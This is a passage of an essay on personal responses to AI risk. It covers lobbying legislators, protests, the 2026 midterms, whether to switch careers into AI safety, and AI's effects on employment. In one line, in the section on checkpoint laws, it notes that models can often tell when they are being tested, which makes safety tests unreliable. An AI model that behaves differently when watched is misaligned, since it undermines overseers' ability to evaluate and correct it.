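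That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but it is the effect of the whole campaign. If it takes 20 callers to produce it, each adds about 0.6 points. State legislators also hear from fewer people than members of Congress do, and no industry was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to oppose the anti-bullying bill. I expect a smaller effect on a federal AI law, and a larger one on a state AI bill that few voters have heard of.

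Wiblin recommends spending a day contacting all your representatives and following up about every six months. A good message gives the writer's address, explains in their own words what worries them, makes one specific request and asks for a reply. He says form letters count for much less, and that a call or a visit will stand out more as AI-written messages fill politicians' inboxes. He also advises people who fear that humans will lose control of AI to say so explicitly, because the office may otherwise file the letter with complaints about electricity bills.

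Choosing the request is the hardest part for a newcomer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes two kinds of law that could slow AI development:

- A *checkpoint* stops a company from making a model more powerful once it reaches a dangerous level of ability, until the company can show that the model is under control. This delays only dangerous systems, but the models can often tell when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests unreliable.
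- A *speed limit* caps the computing power that a company may use to train a model, and raises the cap slowly. It applies before anything dangerous exists, but companies can get around it by finding more efficient methods.

A writer could ask for something narrower without settling that debate, such as legal protection for AI company staff who report dangers, or a duty to report serious incidents to Congress. Wiblin sees signs that very large majorities in Congress might support both measures.

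### Campaigns and marches

PauseAI, the group newcomers hear about most, has recently split. In September, Astral Codex Ten reported an acrimonious break between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, sided with PauseAI Global, and recommended it to anyone outside the United States. It suggested that Americans could put up with PauseAI US, ask PauseAI Global about its plans for the country, or join the smaller StopTheRace.

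StopTheRace asks the heads of AI companies to promise publicly to pause if every other major company does, including the Chinese ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* estimated that half the participants in StopTheRace's protests came from the blog's community and half from groups opposed to data centres. Turnout has been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

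The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, will organise a march in Washington only if 100,000 people first sign up. Signing takes a minute, and under this arrangement, which economists call an *assurance contract*, nobody has to travel unless the crowd will be large.

Large protests can change votes. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, more or less by chance. Where the weather was dry, more people protested, the movement grew more afterwards, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester corresponded to roughly 7 to 14 extra Republican votes. But the Tea Party had sympathetic television coverage and a party ready to absorb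 it, so a protester outside an AI company shouldn't expect as much.

More extreme tactics attract attention but can reduce support for a movement. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and another man started one outside Google DeepMind in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that journalists covered the strikes but neither company responded. Reichstadter had helped to found Stop AI, a separate group from PauseAI, which does not allow civil resistance or direct action. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes experiments in which people who learned of disruptive or destructive protests were less likely to support the movement behind them. A hunger strike harms nobody else, so it may not have the same effect.

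On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety also quickly condemned it, while many Reddit and Instagram users cheered.

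Transformer argues that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because the AI safety field warned of the danger before it had built a movement that could turn fear into political action. One man's alleged crime can't establish that, and a bigger movement would also contain more angry people. But the case is a good reason for a volunteer to join a group with a clear rule against violence, and to take it seriously when a frightened member starts saying there is no other option.

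Volunteers should also find out who funds a campaign. Irreplaceable, which launched in August, planned student walkouts at more than 100 American colleges in October to demand a pause and public control of AI. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week, that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and that its public pages named no donors. One critic called it *astroturfing*, which means disguising a funded campaign as a spontaneous one. Trade unions and political parties also pay organisers, and students can be sincere even when their organisers are paid. Keeping the donors secret is harder to defend, because opponents can then dismiss everyone who took part.

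### Helping a candidate

Experiments give little reason to expect canvassing to change which candidate people choose in a general election. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect was zero. Contact did sometimes persuade voters in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where people can't follow their usual party.

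Canvassing is better at getting supporters to vote. *Field Experiments and the Study of Voter Turnout* (2013), by Donald Green, Mary McGrath and Peter Aronow, found that a conversation at the door raises turnout by about 2.5 percentage points on average. If the student talks to 60 supporters in 15 hours of canvassing, that adds about 1.5 votes (60 × 0.025). This is almost nothing in a national race, but it could matter in a council election or primary decided by 20 votes, particularly if ten friends canvass too.

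The next elections for the House of Representatives are in November 2028, which may be too late if the earliest forecasts are right, but many places hold state and local elections sooner. Volunteers also get to know candidates and their staff. A new legislator may take a call from someone who helped their campaign, and that access is probably worth more than the 1.5 votes.

### Unions, professions and faith groups

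A union or a church already has members, meeting rooms and a mailing list, so its members don't have to build a movement from nothing. It may also have legal or bargaining power. One novelist brought a class action against Anthropic in 2024 for pirating books, and says in *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that it won the largest copyright recovery in history. She also describes the Creators Coalition on AI, which gathers data and runs discussions about AI's effects on film and television.

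The copywriter could join something similar. But a copyright payment compensates authors without making AI safer. Much of what a union wants from AI companies has little to do with losing control of AI, and members will usually be more interested in their jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone raising AI at a union meeting could begin with jobs, then propose a demand that also helps with the larger danger, such as independent testing before a company uses a more powerful system.

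Faith groups can reach people who distrust both Silicon Valley and environmental protesters. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviews Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, who are trying to interest Republicans, parents and faith leaders in AI risk. Brendan helped build the Tea Party. Shapira doubts that coalition-building and small laws will bring action fast enough, while the Steinhausers think they are steps towards regulating superintelligence. Shapira may well be right if takeoff is two years away, but the Steinhausers' approach looks much stronger if it is ten years away. A churchgoer who wants to try it could use *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on humanity in the age of AI, to raise the subject.

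### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won the November elections easily. From January 2027 they will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin.

It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the 2026 midterms. Wiblin guesses that it was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned against data centres and won in Texas and Ohio, despite hundreds of millions of dollars from technology billionaires on the other side. But most Democrats in close races won, whatever they campaigned on. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026) attributes the result mainly to inflation, corruption and exhaustion with President Trump.

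In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026), but about nine in ten said the same of corruption and the cost of living (CBS News election-night report, 2026). Supporting AI regulation didn't guarantee victory for Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker who lost a House primary in the spring after the AI industry spent heavily against him.

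The new Congress still makes some laws more likely. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so if every Democrat supports it, it needs four Republicans. Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favor. A concerned voter in a conservative district may therefore do more by writing to an undecided Republican than a voter elsewhere does by writing to a Democrat who already agrees.

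Congress can also act without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests that it attach AI measures to bills the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence budget, and question AI companies under oath. Constituents would need to persuade only one committee member to ask a particular question at a hearing, such as what each company is currently training and with how much computing power.

Wiblin thinks stronger laws will probably have to wait for another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. He expects the public to play a larger part in that debate, and politicians to need a simple message, probably "ban superintelligence". The copywriter could write a page now that explains what such a ban would cover and what people could still use. Rodriguez points out that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine somebody switching off ChatGPT, although governments could stop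 companies from building more powerful systems while leaving today's available.

### If you live outside the United States

The leading AI companies are mostly American, and foreigners can't vote for Congress, but they can press their own governments to act first. Wiblin thinks that if a middle-sized power declared AI self-improvement a national emergency, other governments would find it easier to do the same. Some countries have more direct influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch voters have some say over a supply that every AI company needs.

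In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, defined as a system that could disempower state authorities. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* compares it to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, but they give constituents something specific to ask about. If the care worker lives in Britain, they could ask in person at one of their MP's regular surgeries, and that could be the most useful hour they spend on this subject all year.

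Protesters elsewhere have tried easier ways to get attention than gathering a crowd. In Warsaw, a group called Democratism sent about 30 robots to chant for regulation outside the Digital Affairs Ministry. Reuters filmed them, but a minister may find them easier to ignore than the same number of voters.

### Could a successful campaign do harm?

Some opponents of slowing AI, such as the investor Marc Andreessen in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argue that any slowdown will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption most generous to Andreessen, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 60 million people, or 0.7 percent of those now alive. The delay would still save more lives than it took if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone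 by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 0.1 percent should oppose a one-year delay, while someone who puts it at 25 percent needs only to believe that a year of extra safety work would remove a small part of it. New medicines take years to test and distribute, which lowers the threshold for supporting a delay. But a delay would also postpone economic growth, and a careless law could block useful systems along with dangerous ones. Campaigners therefore have a reason to ask for limits on new, more powerful models and leave existing medical tools alone.

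Another objection is that a slowdown would help China. Wiblin answers that a treaty would suit both countries if they both thought the race was too dangerous, and that otherwise the United States could offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. The treaty is the attractive option, since sabotage between nuclear powers could start a conflict worse than the race. Campaigners can answer the objection more simply by asking for a pause that begins only if rivals pause too, as StopTheRace does, although such a pause may never begin.

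Many people in AI safety have also feared that mass campaigning would make AI a partisan issue or produce bad laws. Polls show a gap between the parties, although Wiblin says Democrats and Republicans feel roughly the same about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew found that 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, winning over 11 Republican senators will get harder. Leicht worries that the 2028 presidential primaries could pull both parties towards crude populism on AI.

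Popular campaigns against data centres can succeed locally without delaying superintelligence. A town that rejects a data centre may protect its water supply and avoid the noise while the company builds elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. It also notes that most local measures against data centres passed, though 21 of them were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules. The institute opposes a national ban but thinks local communities should decide for themselves.

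Transformer argues for a broader movement anyway. The AI safety field worked for years through long blog posts and private meetings, while industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals took over the public debate. Industry-funded super PACs can outspend safety groups in most races, so the field's main advantage is that many voters agree with it. Transformer argues that worries about jobs, hacking and surveillance can lead people to the larger risks, provided that AI safety advocates give up some control over the message. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people with these worries can still believe in a murderous AI like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

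I find this more convincing than the case for staying quiet, mainly because AI is already a public issue and silence from careful people won't change that. Polarisation is a real danger, but a volunteer can help reduce it by making the same request of both parties, not saying that only one of them cares, and talking first to friends who vote differently.

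## Is useful work outside AI still worth choosing?

Someone who writes to politicians in the evening still has a day job, and that job may already do a lot of good. A care worker keeps old people clean, fed and less frightened. Other people teach children, distribute mosquito nets or campaign for farm animals. Some people who expect an early takeoff want those doing such work to leave it and work on AI instead.

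### The case for leaving

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours made the strongest appeal of this kind in November 2026. She used to hedge when podcast listeners with important jobs asked her whether they should switch to AI safety, because many of them were saving children's lives or protecting animals from torture. She no longer hedges, because she thinks that within 12 to 18 months AI companies could have systems that are smarter than people and that nobody can control or switch off. In that case, 2027 might be the last year when almost anyone other than the companies' top executives could make a difference, though she admits there may be more time.

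She also argues that other problems can wait. If AI kills everyone, there will be nobody left to protect from malaria, and somebody who leaves malaria work for a year can return to it if humanity gets through the transition.

This argument is hard to dismiss because so many lives are at stake. Suppose a charity worker saves five lives a year. A year of work on AI risk would save more lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 1 in 1.6 billion (5 ÷ 8.2 billion). But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether the work raises or lowers the risk. The same arithmetic also supports a few evenings of campaigning, which the charity worker can do without resigning. So the fair comparison is between full-time work on AI risk and the charity job plus whatever the worker can do about AI in their spare time.

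An older argument from effective altruism, which doesn't depend on a takeoff in 2027, is meant for *longtermists*, who believe that most of what matters morally lies in the far future. A superintelligence might destroy humanity, pursue harmless goals of its own, or help people get more of whatever they value, such as knowledge or happy lives. Supporters of the argument say that each outcome would shape everything that came afterwards, so longtermists who put impact first should work on AI. They add that few people are a bad fit, because the field can use assistants, communicators and even novelists.

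This shows that AI matters enormously to longtermists, but not that each of them should work on it directly. A nuclear war would also affect who builds advanced AI and how carefully, so someone who is good at arms control might do more good by staying there. The argument is also weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Even its supporters accept that people may choose other work for personal reasons.

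### Testing the argument

Rodriguez's appeal depends on four premises:

1. Takeoff is likely to come early.
2. People can still change how it goes.
3. This particular person can help to change it by leaving their present work.
4. The present work can wait.

Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff will come early, and people have made mistakes in both directions. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls attending a 2015 effective altruism conference and then writing in Vox that he feared speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poor people and animals. He now says he was plainly wrong to dismiss AI. Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world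 government. Both mistakes are good reasons not to be certain about 2027.

There is some evidence that people can change how takeoff goes. Rodriguez points to a California law that makes the biggest AI companies report how they manage serious risks, and to companies that have begun letting independent evaluators test their models. A commenter on Matthews' essay doubted that AI safety work had reduced the danger much, since companies have their own reasons to want reliable products. Another replied that effective altruists had helped staff government institutes and independent testing groups. Neither could settle the matter, because AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause the kind of disaster this work is supposed to prevent.

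The argument is weakest when applied to a particular person. Matthews mentions three people whose early bets on AI paid off: Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside AI models; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded a research group. We can infer little from their success about the prospects of somebody who can neither code nor manage. Even long experience may not help. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, and several people had said that former government employees were too rigid for AI work.

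Suppose the care worker does one unit of good a year and stops working for six months to look for a job on AI risk. They have a 5 percent chance of finding one that lasts three years, and otherwise they return to care. If the new job does *V* units of good a year, the attempt breaks even when

0.05 × 3 × (*V* − 1) = 0.5,

which gives a *V* of about 4.3. If the job would last only one year before takeoff, *V* has to be 11.

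Those figures apply only if nobody else would do either job. If the care home can't fill the vacancy, the residents lose all of the care worker's help. If an AI safety group's next candidate would do the job 80 percent as well, the care worker adds only the other 20 percent. Over three years, the new job would have to be about 22 times as valuable as the old one (4.3 ÷ 0.2). Rodriguez might well accept that ratio, given what she thinks is at stake. But a donor can apply in the evenings, and the residents lose nothing unless an employer makes an offer.

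Whether work can wait depends on what it is. A researcher studying how to improve hospitals in poor countries might put the project aside for a year. A resident who needs help to reach the toilet tonight can't wait until after the transition, and a child who is seven now will have grown older by 2029. Rethink Priorities adds that a field that pauses loses its experts and funding, so there may be little to return to.

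### What about ten years of experience?

In a discussion about recruiting for AI safety, a reader asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should work on AI. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to switch to AI work regardless of their skills, experience or interests.

One reply said that although some people shouldn't switch, the field needed more than researchers, and self-doubt often held talented people back. Kairos therefore tries to word its rejections to point some applicants towards other options without discouraging those who might read too much into one refusal. Another reply mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, and argued that the world faces an emergency in which many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing.

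The doctors and the critical care nurse mentioned earlier show only that a switch is possible. The replies also focus on what AI safety would gain. After ten years, an outreach worker knows which shelter has a bed and who will accept food only from someone they recognize. A replacement would need a long time to learn this, and hardly any of it would be useful in an AI safety office. Even in an emergency, people are sometimes most useful in the jobs they already have, as most nurses were in the spring of 2020.

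Experience can keep people in a field even when they expect an early takeoff. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50 percent or more. He makes grants for alternatives to meat, and argues that people like him know their own field well, while an experienced employee of an AI charity would make a better AI grantmaker than they would. One reader found it strange to hold such a forecast without reconsidering the job. Conrad agreed, and said that he had been thinking about it for months and might partly be in denial.

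He does sensibly suggest that people who stay read about AI regularly and get to know people who work on it. They should then be able to recognise a real emergency and have less to learn if they need to help. This takes the care worker a few hours a month.

### Would AI make other work pointless?

Rethink Priorities rejects the general conclusion, which some people hold, that AI has made useful work outside the field pointless. It examines the possibilities that AI will soon solve the problems this work addresses, kill everyone, or change the world so much that present plans won't make sense.

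A solution may exist without reaching the people who need it. Scientists have already developed excellent treatments for HIV, but patients still need somebody to pay for and deliver them. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that the loss of American support will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. AI can also help opponents of a cause. It might help scientists grow cheap meat without animals, but also help companies make factory farms larger and more profitable.

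The risk of catastrophe reduces the value of other work less than people often assume. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone in two years. A child whom a mosquito net saves would then live two more years, and otherwise, say, another 60. The net adds an average of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 60 = 45.5 years,

which is only about a quarter less than without the risk.

None of this shows that distributing mosquito nets does as much good as work on AI risk. One commenter objected that Rethink Priorities had answered the claim that AI makes other work useless, but not the more serious claim that work on AI is much more important. Rethink Priorities replied that comparing whole fields was too big a task for the essay. 80,000 Hours does compare them, and concedes that people can make progress more easily on many other problems, but thinks the urgency and importance of AI outweigh this.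 It also admits that it could be wrong, and links to job boards that focus on other causes. The commenter's objection is serious for people with a real chance of contributing to AI safety, but matters much less for people with almost no chance.

### Five kinds of work, three dates

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* distinguishes *fast* help, such as pain relief, from *slow* help, such as education, which benefits people for years. In one hypothetical example, the best fast help does five times as much good as slow help in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. These ratios would hold if fast help produced 5 units of good at once and then nothing, while slow help produced 1 unit a year for 20 years.

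If takeoff ends the benefits after two years, fast help wins by 5 units to 2. If takeoff comes after ten years, slow help wins by 10 to 5, and after 25 years by 20 to 5. With probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent for these dates, slow help produces an average of

0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.6 units.

Fast help becomes the better choice only if the chance of takeoff within two years is above roughly 75 percent. A commenter thought it almost a parody for a funder who expects AGI soon to buy quick relief instead of trying to influence AI. That is a fair criticism of someone with millions to spend, but a care worker with few ways to influence AI can reasonably keep relieving pain.

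The judgements below apply the same distinction to five kinds of work.

| Work | Takeoff in 2 years | Takeoff in 10 years | Takeoff in 25 years | Could it affect how the transition goes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing and care | Nearly full value for people already trained | Full value | Full value | Slightly, by keeping services running during upheaval |
| Teaching | Most long-term benefits at risk | Many benefits arrive in time | Nearly full value | Somewhat, as pupils become voters |
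| Global health | Treatment holds up, but programmes that raise later incomes lose value | Most programmes hold up | Nearly full value | Probably only slightly |
| Animal welfare | Quick improvements hold up, but slow campaigns fail | May gain value if it influences how AI treats animals | Nearly full value | Potentially a lot for animals |
| Pandemic preparedness | Gains value if equipment is ready in time | Gains the most | High value | Yes, by making AI-assisted attacks less deadly |

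The value of care work depends least on when takeoff happens, because it helps people the same day. That is a good reason for the care worker to stay, but a weaker reason for the student to start a three-year nursing degree, which an early takeoff could interrupt. When 80,000 Hours moved its focus to AI in 2025, it still called work to reduce existing suffering "incredibly valuable".

A teacher can influence the transition more if it comes later. Someone who teaches 25 new sixteen-year-olds each year will have taught 50 before a takeoff in 2028 and 250 before one in 2036. The teacher could help pupils weigh evidence and recognise manipulation without telling them what to believe about AI. Pupils also benefit from a kind and interesting school day, whatever happens later.

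Some global health work helps people immediately, and some takes years. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health* suggests less enthusiasm for deworming if AI will soon bring extremely rapid growth, because deworming is meant to improve people's economic position over many years. A mosquito net protects a child as soon as it is hung up. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, writing in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, said that AGI forecasts made no difference to daily work on distributing nets more efficiently. Most people without specialist skills will contribute to this field mainly by donating. The student could also take one of the junior health jobs that 80,000 Hours still advertises, since some of these charities teach staff to estimate carefully what works.

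Animal campaigners may have to change what they do. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* notes that many campaigns against companies take three to five years to make a difference. It suggests that people who expect an early takeoff could choose faster work, such as persuading shrimp farmers to adopt more humane slaughter methods. Conrad thinks advocacy for better regulation of lab-grown meat becomes more valuable if AI will soon speed up the science. But there is little evidence for rebuilding the whole field around AI. Lizka and West (2025) spent about two days on the question for *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* and tentatively concluded that radical changes were not yet justified. The copywriter might find this field easier to enter than AI safety, because campaigns need readable leaflets no matter when a takeoff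 comes.

Pandemic preparedness has the clearest connection to AI. A terrorist needs both ingredients and knowledge to make a biological weapon, so if AI supplies the knowledge, controls on the ingredients become more important. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra suggested that a number of generalists should move from AI to this field, although she put the existential risk from AI at 20 to 30 percent and from biology at 1 to 3 percent. On those figures, to reduce existential risk by the same amount, a person would have to remove a 7 to 30 times larger share of the biological risk than of the AI risk. She thinks this may be possible because biosecurity has fewer workers and more straightforward tasks, such as stockpiling protective equipment and detecting new pathogens. She also says biosecurity isn't her speciality, and one commenter doubted that biology threatens human survival at all.

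Most of those jobs would go to people who are good at operations or analysis, so they have the same barrier as many jobs in AI safety. The care worker could still help by checking that the home has enough masks and teaching new colleagues how to stop infections from spreading. This would also help residents during an ordinary winter flu outbreak.

### Rejection, burnout and family

Rodriguez acknowledges that switching is hard. She warns that applicants may hear nothing and take the silence as a judgment of themselves. Some people never apply at all. She mentions Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after spending two years too daunted by the size of the decision to act. He advises starting small, with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

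An urgent deadline encourages people to overwork, which helps only if the deadline is real. Suppose someone does one and a half times their usual work for a year, then burns out and can do nothing for nine months. If takeoff comes at the end of that first year, they will have done 18 months' work, compared with 12 for a colleague who kept a steady pace. If it comes at 21 months, they will still have done 18 months' work, and the colleague will have done 21. Overworking gets more done only if takeoff comes within 18 months. The extra effort also has to go into useful work, and a beginner would probably spend much of it on courses and applications.

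The care worker already does a tiring job. If several months of evening applications leave them too exhausted to be patient with a confused resident, they should slow the search down or stop it.

Rodriguez would like to spend the next year in a normal job with regular hours, thinking about whether to have a second child. She has decided not to take that year, because she doesn't think she could live with herself if she did. That is her own choice, and other people's circumstances differ. Postponing a pregnancy for a year is riskier at 40 than at 28, and a man whose mother is dying can't spend the year with her later. People are also hardest to replace in their family duties, since a child can't easily get another parent, while an AI safety group can usually hire someone else.

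Philosophers disagree about how much morality can demand. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On this principle, a person might have to give up almost any comfort to prevent human extinction. But in Singer's best-known example, a passer-by is certain to save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and only has to get muddy. Someone who has a 5 percent chance of getting a job, and would do it only slightly better than the next applicant, is far less certain to prevent any harm.

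Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give extra weight to their own lives and projects. If a mother may count a year with her young child ten times as heavily as an impartial observer would, she may stay at home unless the alternative would do more than ten times as much good. The extra weight doesn't excuse her from all other useful work. A letter to a politician takes an hour and hardly affects the child, so even a small chance of doing good may be enough reason to write it.

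Rodriguez addresses her request to people who think they could work on AI safety. Someone who has tested whether they could, without committing much time or money, and found no opening hasn't refused to help. They can go back to working with the residents, the pupils or the animals, and aren't obliged to spend another year applying for AI safety jobs.

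## How can someone earn a living through the transition?

Someone who stays in an ordinary job, or who campaigns only in the evenings, still needs that job to pay the rent. In the past, machines that did part of a job have often raised employment in it, and better machines have later reduced it, so it is too simple to sort jobs into those AI will take and those it won't, as advisers often do.

### How automation can create jobs and then destroy them

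Cash machines are the standard example. They cut the number of tellers in an American bank branch from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones that the total number of tellers rose for about two decades. The tellers counted less money and talked more to customers. Then customers began to bank online. *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (Todd, 2025) dates the peak in teller numbers to 2008, and they have fallen since.

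Radiologists may still be in the first phase. Todd told Qureshi that there are more of them than before and that their average pay in the United States is around $500,000. Technologists have long expected AI to replace radiologists, since it reads scans well. Todd thinks this hasn't happened because radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images, and the rest talking to patients and colleagues or working out whether to trust a scan.

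If AI halves the time spent on images, a radiologist needs five-sixths of the old time for each patient, so output per hour rises by 20 percent. If AI removes that third completely, output rises by 50 percent. What happens to employment then depends on demand:

number of jobs = amount of work customers want ÷ output per worker

The number of jobs grows only if demand grows faster than output per worker. If each radiologist handles 20 percent more scans and hospitals want 30 percent more scans, the number of radiologist jobs rises by about 8 percent (1.3 ÷ 1.2). If hospitals want only 10 percent more scans, the number falls by about 8 percent. Once AI can do all the work for less than a person costs, extra demand no longer creates jobs for people.

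A copywriter is in a weaker position than a radiologist. If drafting takes 80 percent of the working week and AI does all of it, output per hour rises fivefold, and clients would have to want five times as many advertisements to keep as many copywriters busy. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21 percent between 2023 and 2025, which is some evidence that clients don't want that many.

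When prices fall, demand grows much more in some trades than in others. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody files extra tax returns because accountants get cheaper, but people took far more taxi rides when fares fell. Pay can also fall while the number of jobs grows. Ride-sharing apps made it easier to become a driver, so the number of drivers tripled and their pay fell by about 20 percent.

### What has happened to jobs so far

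Young people looking for a first office job have the most reason to worry now. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees to compare occupations by their exposure to AI (roughly, how much of the work a language model could do).

They found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer beginners,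 and few extra people left or were dismissed.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap. That is limited reassurance for the copywriter, because the sample includes only full-time employees and would miss a freelancer who had lost half their clients.

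Nobody has shown that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have. In their main comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the difference shrinks to 9 points and is barely statistically significant. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may hurt them because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In the second case, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

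Other economists have proposed other causes. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work, and a New York Fed analysis found that companies were less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do from home. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they allow for remote work or interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

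Unemployment figures are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use might be common enough to show an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either. They did find some link with remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

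Both sets of findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted a marketing job and now works in a café counts as employed. newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 5.6 percent of recent American graduates were unemployed, while 42 percent had jobs that didn't require a degree. These percentages show how much unemployment figures can miss, but not whether AI raised either one.

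European data hint at the same pattern. Wiener Zeitung's *Arbeitsmarkt wird für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter* reports calculations by the German institute ifo. At the end of 2024, employment in the EU occupations most exposed to AI was 5.2 percent higher than before ChatGPT's release, but employers were hiring noticeably fewer people aged 20 to 24 for work that AI could automate.

If remote work caused the gap, it may stop widening, but if AI did, better models will probably widen it further. The student can't settle which is responsible, but they can ask employers in any field they are considering how many beginners they hired last year.

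### Would wages rise forever or collapse?

Today's AI does some of the tasks in most office jobs. Epoch AI built GATE, an economic model of what happens as AI takes over more of them. In one run that 80,000 Hours describes, AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold by about 2037, then crash to zero once machines are actually doing the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages in the model rise indefinitely.

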